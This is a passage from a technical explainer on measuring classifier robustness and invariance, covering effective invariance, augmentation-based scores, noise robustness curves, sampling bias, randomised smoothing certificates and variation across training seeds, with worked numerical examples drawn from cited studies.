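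| Effective invariance | √(confidence on original × confidence on copy), or 0 if the class changes, averaged over copies | Probabilities | 0.56 | 0.71 |

Lower values are better for entropy and divergence, and higher values are better for the other scores. Model A therefore does better on four of the six scores, and model B does better on accuracy and effective invariance.

Jensen–Shannon divergence is a symmetric version of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For the two sets of probabilities p and q, with average m, it equals ½KL(p‖m) + ½KL(q‖m).

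Agreement is a better score than the largest class share if users will act on the model's answer to the original input, because agreement measures how stable that answer is.

The entropy here measures how a model's answers are spread across the classes, while the entropy check in the last section used the probabilities for a single image. Unlike the largest share, this entropy also depends on how the minority answers are divided. If eleven answers split 6–5–0 or 6–3–2, the largest share is 0.55 in both cases, but the entropy is 0.69 for the first split and 0.99 for the second.

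Ng and colleagues tried negative entropy in place of the largest share and describe it as similar or slightly worse on most measures. For convolutional networks, though, entropy gave a higher Kendall's tau in seven of eight comparisons, by up to 0.034, while for RoBERTa it gave a lower tau in six of eight. When used to predict the convolutional networks' accuracy on reviews, entropy gave errors 0.6 to 0.7 points larger. These differences are too small to justify replacing the simpler score.

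### Adding confidence

Effective invariance comes from Deng, Gould and Zheng (2022), in *On the Strong Correlation Between Model Invariance and Generalization*. For an original and one copy, with confidences p̂ and p̂ₜ in the predicted classes ŷ and ŷₜ,

EI = √(p̂ₜ × p̂) if ŷₜ = ŷ, and 0 otherwise

They object that divergence makes unsure models look steady. When a model spreads its probability over many classes, the probabilities can't move far, so the divergence stays small even if the top class changes. In one of their illustrations, the top class stays the same for both a confident model and an unsure one. Effective invariance is higher for the confident model (0.630) than for the unsure one (0.112), but divergence rates the unsure model as steadier because its value is lower (0.019 against 0.076).

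Deng and colleagues scored 150 public ImageNet models on eight test sets. Of these models, 100 were trained only on the ImageNet training set, 15 were also trained on large collections of unlabelled images, and 35 were pretrained on much larger datasets. The test sets were the ImageNet validation set, three re-collected versions of it, sketches, blurred photographs, artistic renditions, and ImageNet-A, which contains photographs that fool classifiers.

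One transformation rotated each image by 90, 180 and 270 degrees, which moves pixels without blending them, and the other removed the colour. The table gives the correlations between effective invariance and accuracy. Pearson's coefficient measures how well the models fit a straight line, and Spearman's measures how well their ranking by invariance agrees with their ranking by accuracy. Accuracy a is on the scale log(a/(1 − a)), which spreads out values near 0 and 1.

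| Comparison | Pearson | Spearman |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation, main ImageNet comparison | Above 0.915 | Above 0.875 |
| Colour removal, three ImageNet sets | Above 0.840 | Above 0.820 |
| ImageNet-A and blurred photographs, both transformations | Above 0.880 | 0.703 to 0.858 |
| 90 CIFAR-10 models, rotation | Above 0.90 | Above 0.90 |
| 90 CIFAR-10 models, colour removal | Above 0.830 | Above 0.830 |

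The rank correlations are lowest on the two hardest test sets, on which 83 of the models were less than 20% accurate. On these sets, most models with standard training are scattered at the low end, and the linear trend comes from models trained on more data. Part of the overall correlation may therefore reflect a gap between these two groups. Someone choosing among several models with similar training should expect a weaker relation.

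Divergence did much worse on unfamiliar images. Its Pearson correlation with accuracy, which should be negative, was −0.861 on the validation photographs but between −0.297 and 0.131 on three harder sets. The correlation for effective invariance stayed between 0.910 and 0.929 on all four. In a wider comparison, the change in accuracy and the straight-line distance between the probabilities also tracked accuracy poorly on unfamiliar images. Average confidence alone was not enough either. Checking only whether the class stayed the same did better, but effective invariance still correlated more strongly with accuracy.

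Including the model's confidence in the score makes it a better predictor of accuracy but a less pure measure of stability. Suppose a two-class model gives its chosen class a probability of 0.70 on every original and copy. Doubling the raw scores from which the model computes its probabilities raises both that probability and effective invariance from 0.70 to 0.84 without changing any answers. A tester claiming that answers are stable should report agreement or the largest class share, and reserve effective invariance for ranking models by likely accuracy.

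Deng and colleagues also held the model fixed and varied the test set, using the damaged photographs of ImageNet-C. For each of three networks, accuracy and effective invariance correlated above 0.93 across the sets. The same kind of comparison mostly failed on text. Ng and colleagues ranked the domains for each model by neighbourhood invariance and compared this ranking with the model's accuracy in each domain. For RoBERTa on reviews, the average tau was between 0.01 and 0.27, depending on the text method, though each tau is noisy because it covers only nine domains. Ng and colleagues suggest that the best level of smoothness may vary from one kind of text to another. A classifier with a neighbourhood invariance of 0.92 on book reviews and 0.88 on toy reviews therefore isn't necessarily less accurate on toy reviews.

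### A weighted score from a contest

*Robustness to Augmentations as a Generalization Metric* (Aithal, Kashyap and Subramanyam, 2021) describes an earlier score that combines several transformations of the training images, with a separate penalty for each. The score was the runner-up entry in Predicting Generalization in Deep Learning, a contest to predict how well trained networks would do on new data. The penalty is the change in the predicted class's probability if the altered image keeps that class, and a fixed weight for that transformation if the class changes.

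The contest measured entries by conditional mutual information, which is how much information an entry gives about generalisation once the training settings are known. The table shows three submissions, each with a public score on models the entrants could use for tuning and a private score on hidden models.

| Weight or result | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Saturation | 1 | 1 | 1 |
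| Crop and resize | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Edge map (Sobel filter) | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Brightness | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Flip plus saturation | 12 | 9 | 12 |
| Erased patch | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Worst-case small noise | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Public score | 33.67 | 40.9 | 41.8 |
| Private score | 9.16 | 9.25 | 10.6 |

Suppose the predicted probability of "cat" falls from 0.9 to 0.8 when an image is flipped, and the predicted class changes when the image is brightened and also when it is both flipped and saturated. Under the third set of weights, the penalties are 0.1, 1 and 12, for a total of 13.1. Nearly all of that total comes from the combined flip and saturation.

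Aithal and colleagues set the weights by experiment. They say that changes to texture are strong and deserve light penalties, yet they give the edge map, which removes most of the texture, a higher weight than brightness. Between the first and third submissions, the public score rose by 8.1 points and the private score by only 1.4, so much of the benefit of tuning may have been specific to the public models. Those models included classifiers of photographed house numbers, where flipping an image usually makes its label wrong.

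A network usually classifies its training images correctly, so its prediction on the original image is a good substitute for the label. On unfamiliar data that prediction is often wrong, so Ng and colleagues compare all the predictions with one another and give every transformation the same weight, which leaves nothing to tune.

### When the output is a number

A model that predicts a price or a death rate has no classes to count. Levene and Harris (2026), in *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs*, measure its error instead. They add Gaussian noise to the numeric inputs, in proportion to each input's standard deviation, and leave categories such as sex alone. Their method needs only the model's outputs, but it also needs the true values. The score θ is the smallest number that satisfies

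P(mean squared error on the noisy inputs ≤ θ) ≥ 0.95

They estimate it by drawing the noise many times. For classifiers, they replace mean squared error with the Brier score, the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the correct answer, scaled so that the worst possible prediction scores 1. They divide θ by the error without noise and plot the result against the noise level to get a robustness curve. They also define a label-free version that compares the output on each noisy input with the output on the original input.

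The experiments used one small network for each of five datasets. The table gives the noise level, in standard deviations, at which θ reaches twice the original error, with noise on every numeric input. The index compares the shapes of the fitted curves, and a higher value is supposed to mean a more robust model.

| Dataset | Noise that doubles the error | Index |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer deaths by year | 0.055 | 0.987 |
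| Flu vaccination | 0.073 | 0.663 |
| Breast cancer | 0.303 | 0.404 |
| Heart disease | More than 1 | 0.276 |
| Handwritten digits | 0.153 | 0.171 |

The cancer-deaths network has the best index, although its error doubles at a lower noise level than any other network's. The index rescales every curve to run from 0 to 1 before comparing them, which removes differences in how much the error grows. On the fitted curves, the cancer-deaths error can grow to about 242 times its original value, and the heart-disease error to only 2.2 times. The noise level at which the error doubles is easier to interpret.

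Even that figure makes accurate models look too sensitive to noise. The digit network's original Brier score is 0.014, so doubling it gives about 0.027, roughly a quarter of the heart-disease network's score without noise. The raw errors should appear next to the ratio. The two regression datasets have just 31 rows each, and Levene and Harris tested those networks on the same rows they had trained on, so the results illustrate the method but are weak evidence about real models. This kind of noise is better suited to measurements such as blood pressure, where it resembles instrument error, than to photographs.

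### When the output is free text

Two written answers can agree without sharing a word, so a person or a program has to judge whether they match. If a customer asks how long a battery lasts, "until the evening" and "about ten hours" may or may not count as the same answer, depending on why the customer asked.

For short factual answers, simple rules help a lot, such as treating different forms of the same number as equal. Testers can also grade each answer as right or wrong and compare the grades, but then two different wrong answers count as agreement. For longer answers, testers use a similarity score or a second language model as judge, as Hua and colleagues did. A similarity score caused many of the false alarms in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025), so the errors of either method are worth measuring.

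Let a be the true share of copies whose answers match the original's. Suppose the judge separates matching answers with probability e₁ and accepts different ones with probability e₂. Then

observed agreement = a(1 − e₁) + (1 − a)e₂

Suppose the judge wrongly separates 5% of matching pairs (e₁ = 0.05) and wrongly matches 10% of different pairs (e₂ = 0.10). Models with true agreement of 0.90 and 0.80 then score 0.865 and 0.78, so their order is still correct. But if the first model writes longer answers and the judge wrongly separates 15% of its matching pairs, its score falls to 0.775, below the second model's. To catch this, people should check a sample of the judge's decisions for each model separately.

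Agreement with the original is more practical here than the largest class share. With eleven answers, comparing each of the others to the original takes 10 comparisons, while comparing all pairs takes 55. The pairwise judgments also may not sort the answers into consistent groups. For example, a judge might match "nine hours" with "ten hours" and "ten hours" with "eleven hours", but not "nine hours" with "eleven hours".

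Many language models also choose their words at random, so they can give different answers to the same question. A tester can turn off this randomness or ask the original question repeatedly to measure its effect. If repeated answers to the original agree 92% of the time and answers to rewordings agree with the original 85% of the time, only the 7-point difference is due to the wording.

### Why few copies inflate the largest share

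The largest class share is biased upwards because it uses whichever class happens to appear most often in the sample. Suppose a model answers "positive" on exactly half of a neighbourhood, so the true score is 0.5. With two random copies, the answers match half the time, scoring 1, and differ half the time, scoring 0.5, so the expected score is 0.75. The bias shrinks with more copies and is smaller when one class clearly dominates.

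| True largest share | 2 draws | 10 draws | 100 draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| 0.7 | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| 0.9 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

Scores from tests with different numbers of draws are therefore not comparable. A model that scores 0.79 with two draws may be no steadier than one that scores 0.70 with 100 draws.

Rankings can stay the same because every column of the table is in the same order. Ng and colleagues checked this with convolutional networks on reviews of toys, using SSMBA, EDA and back-translation. Tau rose only slightly as they increased the number of samples, counting the original, from 2 to 100.

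The result for two samples is less surprising than it looks, because the score then ranks models exactly as agreement with the original does. An input scores 1 if the answers to the original and its one copy match and 0.5 if they don't, so the average over a dataset is (1 + agreement)/2. Using 2,000 reviews also averages out most of the random variation in individual comparisons.

The order can still change if models are unstable in different ways. Suppose one model is steady on half its inputs and evenly split on the other half, for a true average of 0.75, while another has a true score of 0.80 on every input. With two random draws, the first model's expected score is 0.875 and the second's is 0.84. With ten, the first is still slightly ahead, at 0.81 to 0.80. The second model takes the lead only with many more draws (0.80 to 0.77 at a hundred). Agreement with the original doesn't have this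 bias, because the average share of matching copies equals the true value for any number of draws.

### More inputs or more copies

In the same experiment, reducing the number of test reviews did more harm. As Ng and colleagues cut the test set in stages from 2,000 reviews to 10, the scores became noisier and correlated less with accuracy.

The reason is that inputs differ from one another, and extra copies of the same input can't average that difference away. For M inputs with N copies each, the variance of the average agreement is

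(V_between + V_within/N) / M

V_between is the variance of true agreement across inputs, and V_within is the variance of a single draw for a given input, averaged over inputs. Adding copies reduces only the second term, while adding inputs reduces both.

If the model always keeps its answer on four fifths of inputs and keeps it half the time on the rest, then V_between is 0.04 and V_within is 0.05. The table shows three ways to divide about 4,000 model runs, including one on each original input.

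| Inputs | Copies of each | Standard error of the average |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 1 | 0.7 points |
| 364 | 10 | 1.1 points |
| 40 | 99 | 3.2 points |

With only 40 inputs, even unlimited copies would leave a standard error of almost 3.2 points. Extra copies make more sense when inputs are scarce, as with scans of a rare disease, or when the purpose is to find fragile inputs. If every model gets the same inputs and copies, the comparison between models is usually more precise than these figures imply, because a hard input tends to lower all the scores.

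### How many copies one input needs

An average over a dataset can be precise while the score for each input remains very rough. Suppose a tester draws ten independent copies of one scan and the diagnosis never changes. If the true failure rate is r, the probability of seeing no change is (1 − r)¹⁰. This falls to 5% when r is 0.26, so at 95% confidence the failure rate could still be as high as 26%. In general, the upper limit after n draws without a change is

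r = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n when n is large

After 100 draws without a change, the confidence limit falls to 3%. Lowering it to 1% takes 299 draws without a change. The limit applies to copies drawn from q(x'|x) as a group, so a rare copy might still change the model's output. It also assumes that the draws are independent, and five rewordings that a language model wrote in a single reply are not. If the neighbourhood is small enough, it is better to test all of it. RandAugment with one operation at a fixed strength can produce as few as 19 different copies of a photograph, and testing all 19 makes a confidence limit unnecessary.

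Ten copies are also too few for a reliable list of fragile inputs. An input that fails on 10% of its copies will show no failures in ten draws about 35% of the time. Inputs can also look more fragile than they are. Among 1,000 inputs that each fail on 5% of copies, about 86 will fail at least twice in ten draws and appear to have a failure rate of 20% or more. To report a failure rate for the worst inputs, a tester should therefore use the first ten copies only to select them, then draw 100 new copies of each to estimate the rate.

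## When a high score misleads

A high neighbourhood score can mislead even when every copy has the same correct answer as the original and the tester draws plenty of copies. For example, the model may give nearly the same answer to every input, or it may fail only on copies too rare to appear in random draws.

### Nearly constant answers

A classifier that puts every input in one class has a neighbourhood invariance of 1 under any transformation. Few working models do this on familiar data, but a model can start to favour one class when its inputs stop resembling its training data. Adding confidence to the score doesn't help, because a model can predict the same class every time with high confidence.

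The sign to look for is a lopsided set of predictions. Suppose a sentiment classifier calls 95% of restaurant reviews positive. Its answers to two unrelated reviews then match 90.5% of the time (0.95² + 0.05²), so an agreement of 0.96 between copies and originals is less impressive than it looks. One correction is to rescale the agreement so that 0 means no better than unrelated inputs and 1 means perfect:

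corrected agreement = (agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The first classifier's corrected agreement is (0.96 − 0.905)/0.095, or 0.58. A second classifier that calls half the reviews positive has a chance agreement of 0.5, and if its copies agree with their originals 90% of the time, its corrected agreement is 0.80. The second classifier therefore scores higher after correction, even though its raw agreement is lower.

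Lopsided predictions aren't always wrong, since most restaurant reviews may be positive. A hundred labelled reviews would be enough to check. If 60 of them are positive and the classifier labels 95 as positive, it has stopped telling the two classes apart. The published evidence that steadiness correlates with accuracy comes from uncorrected scores, so the corrected score is better used as a warning than as a way to rank models.

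### How far the data can move

Ng and colleagues built a toy problem to see what happens to the measure as the test data move away from the training data. The task is to decide whether a point lies inside or outside a sphere of radius 1 in 16 dimensions.

1. They drew 1,000 training points from a small cloud centred on the sphere's north pole, with a variance of 0.005.
2. They trained 200 small networks on these points, giving each network a random share of wrong labels between 0% and 30% so that some would learn better than others.
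3. They drew new clouds at 40 distances from the north pole, up to the opposite pole, with five clouds at each distance.
4. For each cloud, they measured every network's accuracy and its invariance to steps of up to 0.01 around the sphere, then computed Kendall's tau between the two.

Tau was high close to the training data and fell to about zero at a distance of π/4 (45 degrees). Beyond that it was negative, so steadier networks tended to be less accurate. Average thresholded confidence (ATC), which uses the model's confidence and takes less compute, gave almost identical results.

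The geometry suggests why. Near the north pole, "outside" means "higher up", and a network can do well there with a flat boundary at a height of about 1. Clouds 45 degrees away are centred at a height of 0.71 with a standard deviation of 0.07, so almost none of their points reach that boundary and the network consistently calls them "inside". But if the clouds spread equally in all 16 directions, about 70% of their points are outside, because sideways steps also lead away from a curved surface. The constant answer is then right only about 30% of the time, and a network whose answers vary will often do better.

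Testers can't measure the distance between phone reviews and film reviews in degrees, so they can't use the toy result to decide when to stop trusting the score. The real experiments give a rough idea of when to stop. The table compares tau on new data from the training domain with tau on unfamiliar domains, using RandAugment for images and SSMBA for text.

| Models | Neighbourhood, own domain | Neighbourhood, new domains | ATC-MC, own domain | ATC-MC, new domains |
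|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large photographs | 0.845 | 0.724 | 0.942 | 0.691 |
| Small photographs | 0.793 | 0.768 | 0.682 | 0.544 |
| Digits | 0.733 | 0.642 | 0.844 | 0.682 |
| Reviews, CNN | 0.629 | 0.677 | 0.467 | 0.517 |
| Reviews, RoBERTa | 0.838 | 0.832 | 0.749 | 0.722 |
| Pairs, CNN | 0.704 | 0.570 | 0.706 | 0.568 |
| Pairs, RoBERTa | 0.771 | 0.750 | 0.748 | 0.581 |

Most of the drops for neighbourhood invariance are small, so these domains seem to lie on the near side of the sphere. Clinical notes were further away for the CNNs. When Ng and colleagues compared CNNs from all training domains together, SSMBA's tau fell from 0.534 on ordinary sentence pairs to 0.080 on clinical ones. ATC-MC fell from 0.446 to −0.106, the kind of reversal seen in the toy problem. The drops were much smaller for RoBERTa models on the same notes, so the useful range depends on the model as well as the data.

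A tester working in an unfamiliar domain should label a small sample and check whether the models with steadier predictions under augmentation are also more accurate there. If they aren't, adding more augmented copies of each input won't make the score a better guide to accuracy.

### One model on several test sets

All the results in the table above compare different models on the same data. Scores are much less reliable for predicting which domains a single text model is most accurate on. Ng and colleagues ranked each model's domains by score and by accuracy, and the table below gives the average tau between the two rankings.

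| Score | Reviews, CNN | Reviews, RoBERTa | Pairs, CNN | Pairs, RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSMBA | 0.360 | 0.010 | 0.022 | 0.260 |
| EDA | 0.431 | 0.266 | 0.102 | 0.335 |
| Back-translation | 0.505 | 0.245 | 0.089 | 0.333 |
| Random tokens | 0.570 | 0.150 | 0.226 | 0.440 |
| ATC-MC | 0.539 | 0.224 | 0.223 | 0.239 |

A tau of 0.010 means that SSMBA ordered about 50.5% of the pairs of domains correctly, which is no better than chance. Yet SSMBA had the highest tau of any method when the same RoBERTa models were compared with each other on the same reviews.

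For unrelated rankings of nine domains, tau has a standard deviation of 0.27. Averaging over many models reduces this noise, but less than it would if the models were independent samples, because they all share the same few domains. The small gaps in the table therefore mean little. The 2022 and 2023 versions of the study differ on whether neighbourhood invariance beats ATC here. The best neighbourhood beats ATC in every column, sometimes by almost nothing, but SSMBA does worse than ATC in three of the four.

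If each kind of text has its own best level of smoothness, as Ng and colleagues suggest, a model should be judged by how close it comes to that level. Suppose the best level is 0.97 for book reviews and 0.89 for toy reviews, perhaps because toy reviews are shorter, so changing one word alters more of the review. A classifier that scores 0.92 on books and 0.88 on toys is 0.05 below the best level for books but only 0.01 below it for toys, so it may well be more accurate on toys despite its lower score. This problem doesn't arise when two models are tested on the same toy reviews, because the best level is the same for both.

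This explanation is plausible but untested. A simpler possibility is that the same nominal strength alters text from some domains more than others. SSMBA's language model may restore most of the hidden words in ordinary prose but far fewer in reviews full of product names. Random replacement alters text from every domain equally, which might be why it has the highest tau in three of the four columns.

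Images may be easier, since Deng and colleagues found strong correlations across damaged versions of the ImageNet photographs. But those test sets differ only in the damage, so they are much more alike than books and toys. To compare domains that differ in content, a tester needs some labels from each.

### Training on the test's own augmentation

Developers often train on the transformations a tester is likely to choose. Two findings about this seem to conflict.

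Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, found that training augmentations reduce errors most on corruptions that look similar to them. They then built test sets from corruptions unlike those in ImageNet-C, and several popular augmentation methods reduced errors much less on these. Good scores on ImageNet-C had made the models seem more robust in general than they were.

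Ng and colleagues, however, found that training on flips and crops hardly harmed the flip-and-crop test. Under the other three image neighbourhoods, tau rose slightly with this training, for instance from 0.768 to 0.794 for translation.

Both findings can be true because Mintun and colleagues measured how many errors a model makes, while tau depends only on the order of the models. The invented scores below are for three classifiers, each trained once without crops and once with them. For simplicity, training on crops does not change their accuracy on new data.

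| Classifier | Accuracy on new data | Crop score, trained without crops | Crop score, trained with crops |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 0.80 | 0.93 |
| B | 84% | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| C | 88% | 0.88 | 0.97 |

Within either column, the scores rank the classifiers perfectly, with a tau of 1. But anyone who reads 0.93 as general robustness will overrate classifier A. Comparing across the two columns also fails, because A trained with crops beats C trained without them.

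Mixed groups are the main risk, though they may do less harm in practice than in this example. The study's 216 ResNets appear to be its two groups combined, since their average R² and tau lie between the two groups' figures for all four neighbourhoods. Tau for flips and crops was about 0.61 across all 216 models, close to its value within either group. Training with flips and crops also usually makes photograph classifiers more accurate, so accuracy and steadiness would tend to rise together. A developer who trained only for a high score could increase steadiness without improving accuracy.

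In *How Data Augmentation Shapes Neural Representations*, He, Williams and Harvey (2026) trained image classifiers with different kinds and amounts of augmentation, then compared the networks' internal responses to unaltered photographs. Each network's responses to 10,000 test images form a cloud of points. The researchers centred each cloud, scaled it to a standard size, and rotated or reflected one cloud to match another as closely as possible. They used the remaining angle between the two clouds as the distance between the networks.

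As He and colleagues increased the noise in training, the networks' representations moved along a smooth path. The researchers could predict how much noise a network had trained on from its responses to clean images. Other augmentations, such as rotation or cropping, moved the representations in different directions. Training on one kind of change doesn't seem to have the same effect as training on another, which fits the finding of Mintun and colleagues. However, the distances between networks describe their representations and don't indicate which network is steadier or more accurate.

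If a model scores much higher on transformations it trained on than on others, that is a sign that the high score is misleading. A tester should ask which augmentations the developers used and include at least one neighbourhood that none of the models trained on. If the training recipe is secret, testing with several unrelated transformations is safer than using one.

### Average, probabilistic and worst-case robustness

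Let p(x) be the probability that a copy drawn from q(x'|x) changes the model's answer. Three common kinds of robustness treat this probability differently.

- **Average robustness** is 1 − p(x), averaged over the inputs.
- **Probabilistic robustness** sets a tolerance ρ, such as 5%, and counts the inputs for which p(x) is no higher than ρ.
- **Worst-case robustness** counts the inputs for which no copy in the neighbourhood changes the answer.

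Suppose model A changes its answer on 1% of the copies of every input. Model B never changes its answer on 95% of inputs, but on the other 5% it changes its answer for 20% of the copies.

| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Average robustness | 99% | 99% |
| Probabilistic, tolerance 5% | 100% | 95% |
| Probabilistic, tolerance 0.5% | 0% | 95% |
| Worst case | 0% | 95% |

The average score doesn't distinguish the two models, and changing the tolerance reverses their ranking. A claim of probabilistic robustness therefore means little unless it states the tolerance ρ and the sampling distribution q. The worst case depends only on which copies the neighbourhood contains, not on q. In a continuous neighbourhood, a model that fails only at a rotation of exactly 17.3 degrees can have a failure probability of zero and still fail in the worst case.

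Whether to use the average, a tolerance or the worst case depends on where the altered inputs come from. The average or a tolerance suits the tilt of a drone's camera, since nobody chooses the angle. A spammer will keep rewording a message until it gets through, so the worst case is more relevant for a spam filter. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (Robey, 2024) also treats probabilistic robustness as a training goal, to balance average and worst-case performance.

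### Failures that random draws miss

If one copy in 10,000 changes the answer, ten random draws have a 0.1% chance of including such a copy, and even 1,000 draws have only a 9.5% chance. The confidence limits for a single input allow for the possibility of missing such a copy, but they don't show which copy it is.

A search can look for the altered copies on which a model does worst. If only an angle and a shift can vary, the search can try a grid of settings, which is how Engstrom and colleagues found the worst rotation for each photograph. When there are too many possible copies for a grid, a search can use the model's outputs on earlier copies to choose the next ones, moving towards copies on which the model is less confident. If the model gets any of these copies wrong, it isn't robust in the worst case, provided the copy's correct answer hasn't changed. Finding no failure is much weaker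 evidence that the model is robust, since a better search might have found one.

*A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (Webb, Rainforth and colleagues, 2019) combines the two approaches to estimate the probability of rare failures. The method adapts multi-level splitting, a technique for simulating rare events. It requires a measure of how close each copy comes to changing the model's answer, such as the original class's score minus the highest score among the other classes. A simplified version works like this.

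1. Draw 1,000 copies at random and keep the 100 with the smallest lead. The largest lead among those 100 becomes the first level.
2. Make small random changes to the survivors to get 1,000 new copies that are all at or below that level, spread as q would spread them.
3. Keep the 100 with the smallest lead again, set the next level, and repeat until the rival class wins.

Each level has a probability of about 0.1 given the one before, and the probability of failure is the product of these probabilities. If the rival wins after six levels, the probability of failure is about 0.1⁶, or one in a million. Plain random sampling would need a million draws on average to find one such failure, while splitting needs several thousand copies plus the extra model runs for the small changes in the second step.

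The method gives a certain result only when it finds a failure. If it finds none, its low estimate is still statistical. The method also needs the model's probabilities and a way to change a copy slightly while respecting q, which is easy with pixel noise or angles but much harder with paraphrases from a commercial language model.

### Turning a score into a guarantee

High neighbourhood invariance at one input guarantees nothing about nearby inputs. Randomised smoothing gets a guarantee by changing the classifier. The new classifier draws many copies of an input from q, runs the old one on each, and returns the most common answer, so the shares that a neighbourhood test measures determine its output.

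The guarantee comes from the overlap between the copies made before and after a small change to the input. Suppose q rotates a photograph by an angle drawn uniformly between −30 and 30 degrees. If someone first turns the photograph by 5 degrees, the angles run from −25 to 35, and 55 of the 60 degrees are shared with the original range. If we ignore the corners that rotation cuts off, the two sets of copies overlap by about 92%, so no class can gain or lose more than about 8% of the votes. If "cat" had 80% of the votes and the next class had 15%, "cat" will still have the most votes.

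In general, let p_A be the winner's share, p_B the runner-up's, and δ the part of the distribution that doesn't overlap. The winner can't change if

p_A − p_B > 2δ

In the rotation example, δ is the angle divided by 60, so the guarantee holds for turns of up to about 19 degrees.

*SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) applies this idea to word substitution. Each word has a list of related words, and the smoothed classifier replaces every word in a text with a random draw from its list. When someone swaps a word for a synonym, the synonym has its own list, which shares most of its entries with the original word's list. If several words are swapped, the total overlap is the product of the overlaps for each word.

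Suppose the review is "The battery lasts all day and the screen is sharp", and each word's list has ten words and shares at least nine with the list of any permitted synonym. There are two classes, and "positive" has 85% of the votes.

| Words swapped | Smallest overlap | Smallest possible share for "positive" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 75% |
| 2 | 81% | 66% |
| 3 | 73% | 58% |
| 4 | 66% | 51% |
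| 5 | 59% | 44% |

No choice of four word swaps can change the classifier's answer. With five, the classifier may still be right, but the guarantee no longer applies.

The 85% has to be a lower confidence limit, because the tester can't run every combination of words. If 870 of 1,000 random copies come out positive, the lower limit is about 85%, and the guarantee holds with 95% confidence. Ten copies are too few, even if all ten come out positive.

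The guarantee applies only to the voting classifier, so a company that certifies the vote but deploys the original network to save computation has no guarantee. The guarantee also covers only the swaps in the synonym table. If the table wrongly lists "dim" as a synonym of "sharp", the classifier is certified to give the same answer when the answer should change, much like the certified digit classifier that Tramèr and colleagues tested.

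Most of the text neighbourhoods in earlier sections can't support a certificate of this kind. To calculate δ, a tester has to know how much the copies of one text overlap with the copies of its neighbour. This overlap is simple to calculate for word lists of equal size, but hard to calculate for back-translation or SSMBA.

### Different seeds, different robustness

A seed is the number that fixes the random choices in training, such as a network's starting weights. In *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, Le and Cao (2026) trained ten small networks on handwritten digits and ten on photographs of Mars that may show frost. The networks in each group differed only in their seed, and training stopped once a network reached a set accuracy.

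Each network was then tested on the same 100 images with a verifier, a program that tries to prove that no change to the pixels within a given limit alters the network's answer. This property is worst-case robustness in a distance ball, without any voting. The last column shows how well a network's result on the first 50 images predicts its result on the other 50.

| Images | Largest pixel change | Average share proved robust | Standard deviation across seeds | Correlation between halves |
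|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 0.006 | 81.6% | 22.3 points | 0.989 |
| Digits | 0.007 | 54.3% | 28.9 points | 0.986 |
| Digits | 0.008 | 22.3% | 20.5 points | 0.966 |
| Mars | 0.0003 | 77.3% | 6.0 points | 0.834 |
| Mars | 0.0005 | 67.5% | 4.9 points | 0.416 |
| Mars | 0.0006 | 62.1% | 5.9 points | 0.311 |
| Mars | 0.0007 | 55.8% | 6.3 points | 0.455 |
| Mars | 0.0008 | 48.4% | 6.0 points | 0.576 |
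| Mars | 0.0009 | 39.1% | 11.8 points | 0.733 |

The accuracy of the digit networks had a standard deviation of only 0.057 points, so networks with nearly equal accuracy can differ widely in proved robustness. Le and Cao also surveyed 11 papers that report gains in certified robustness. The largest gain was 9.85 points, and none of the papers gave confidence intervals.

Part of the striking digit result comes from measuring at a single limit. Between 0.006 and 0.008, the average share falls by 59 points, or about 30 points for every 0.001. A network that tolerates changes 0.001 larger than another's could score about 30 points higher at the same limit, so the spread of 28.9 points may reflect tolerances that differ by only about a seventh. Showing the share at several limits for each seed would make the size of this difference clear.

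The evidence from the Mars images is weaker than Le and Cao suggest. They report that the spread across seeds is significantly larger than 8.5 points, the second-largest gain in their survey (p = 0.046). But they tested only the limit with the largest spread, and the spread at the other five limits was between 4.9 and 6.3 points. They also read the low correlations as a sign that a lucky seed may not stay lucky on new data. With 50 images, though, chance alone can move a result by about 7 points, which is as large as most of the differences between seeds, so the halves would disagree even if some networks were slightly more robust. Lucky seeds did stay lucky on the digits, where the differences were large.

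Two features of the design also limit the comparison with published gains. The verifier had five minutes for each image, so an image it couldn't prove robust may still be robust. The networks also had ordinary training, while the work in the surveyed papers was meant to improve certified robustness. That difference could make the papers' results more or less sensitive to the seed.

Average scores over random copies may vary less between seeds, because one bad copy doesn't decide the result. But this isn't guaranteed, because in experiments by He et al., changing the seed altered a network's representations about as much as mild augmentation did. Strong augmentation had a larger effect.

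Variation between seeds matters when someone claims that one training method produces more robust models than another, but not when they are testing one finished model, because the score describes that model. If the standard deviation between seeds is 11.8 points, comparing two methods takes about 18 networks per method before a difference of 8 points is twice its standard error. If the standard deviation is 28.9 points, it takes more than 100 networks per method.
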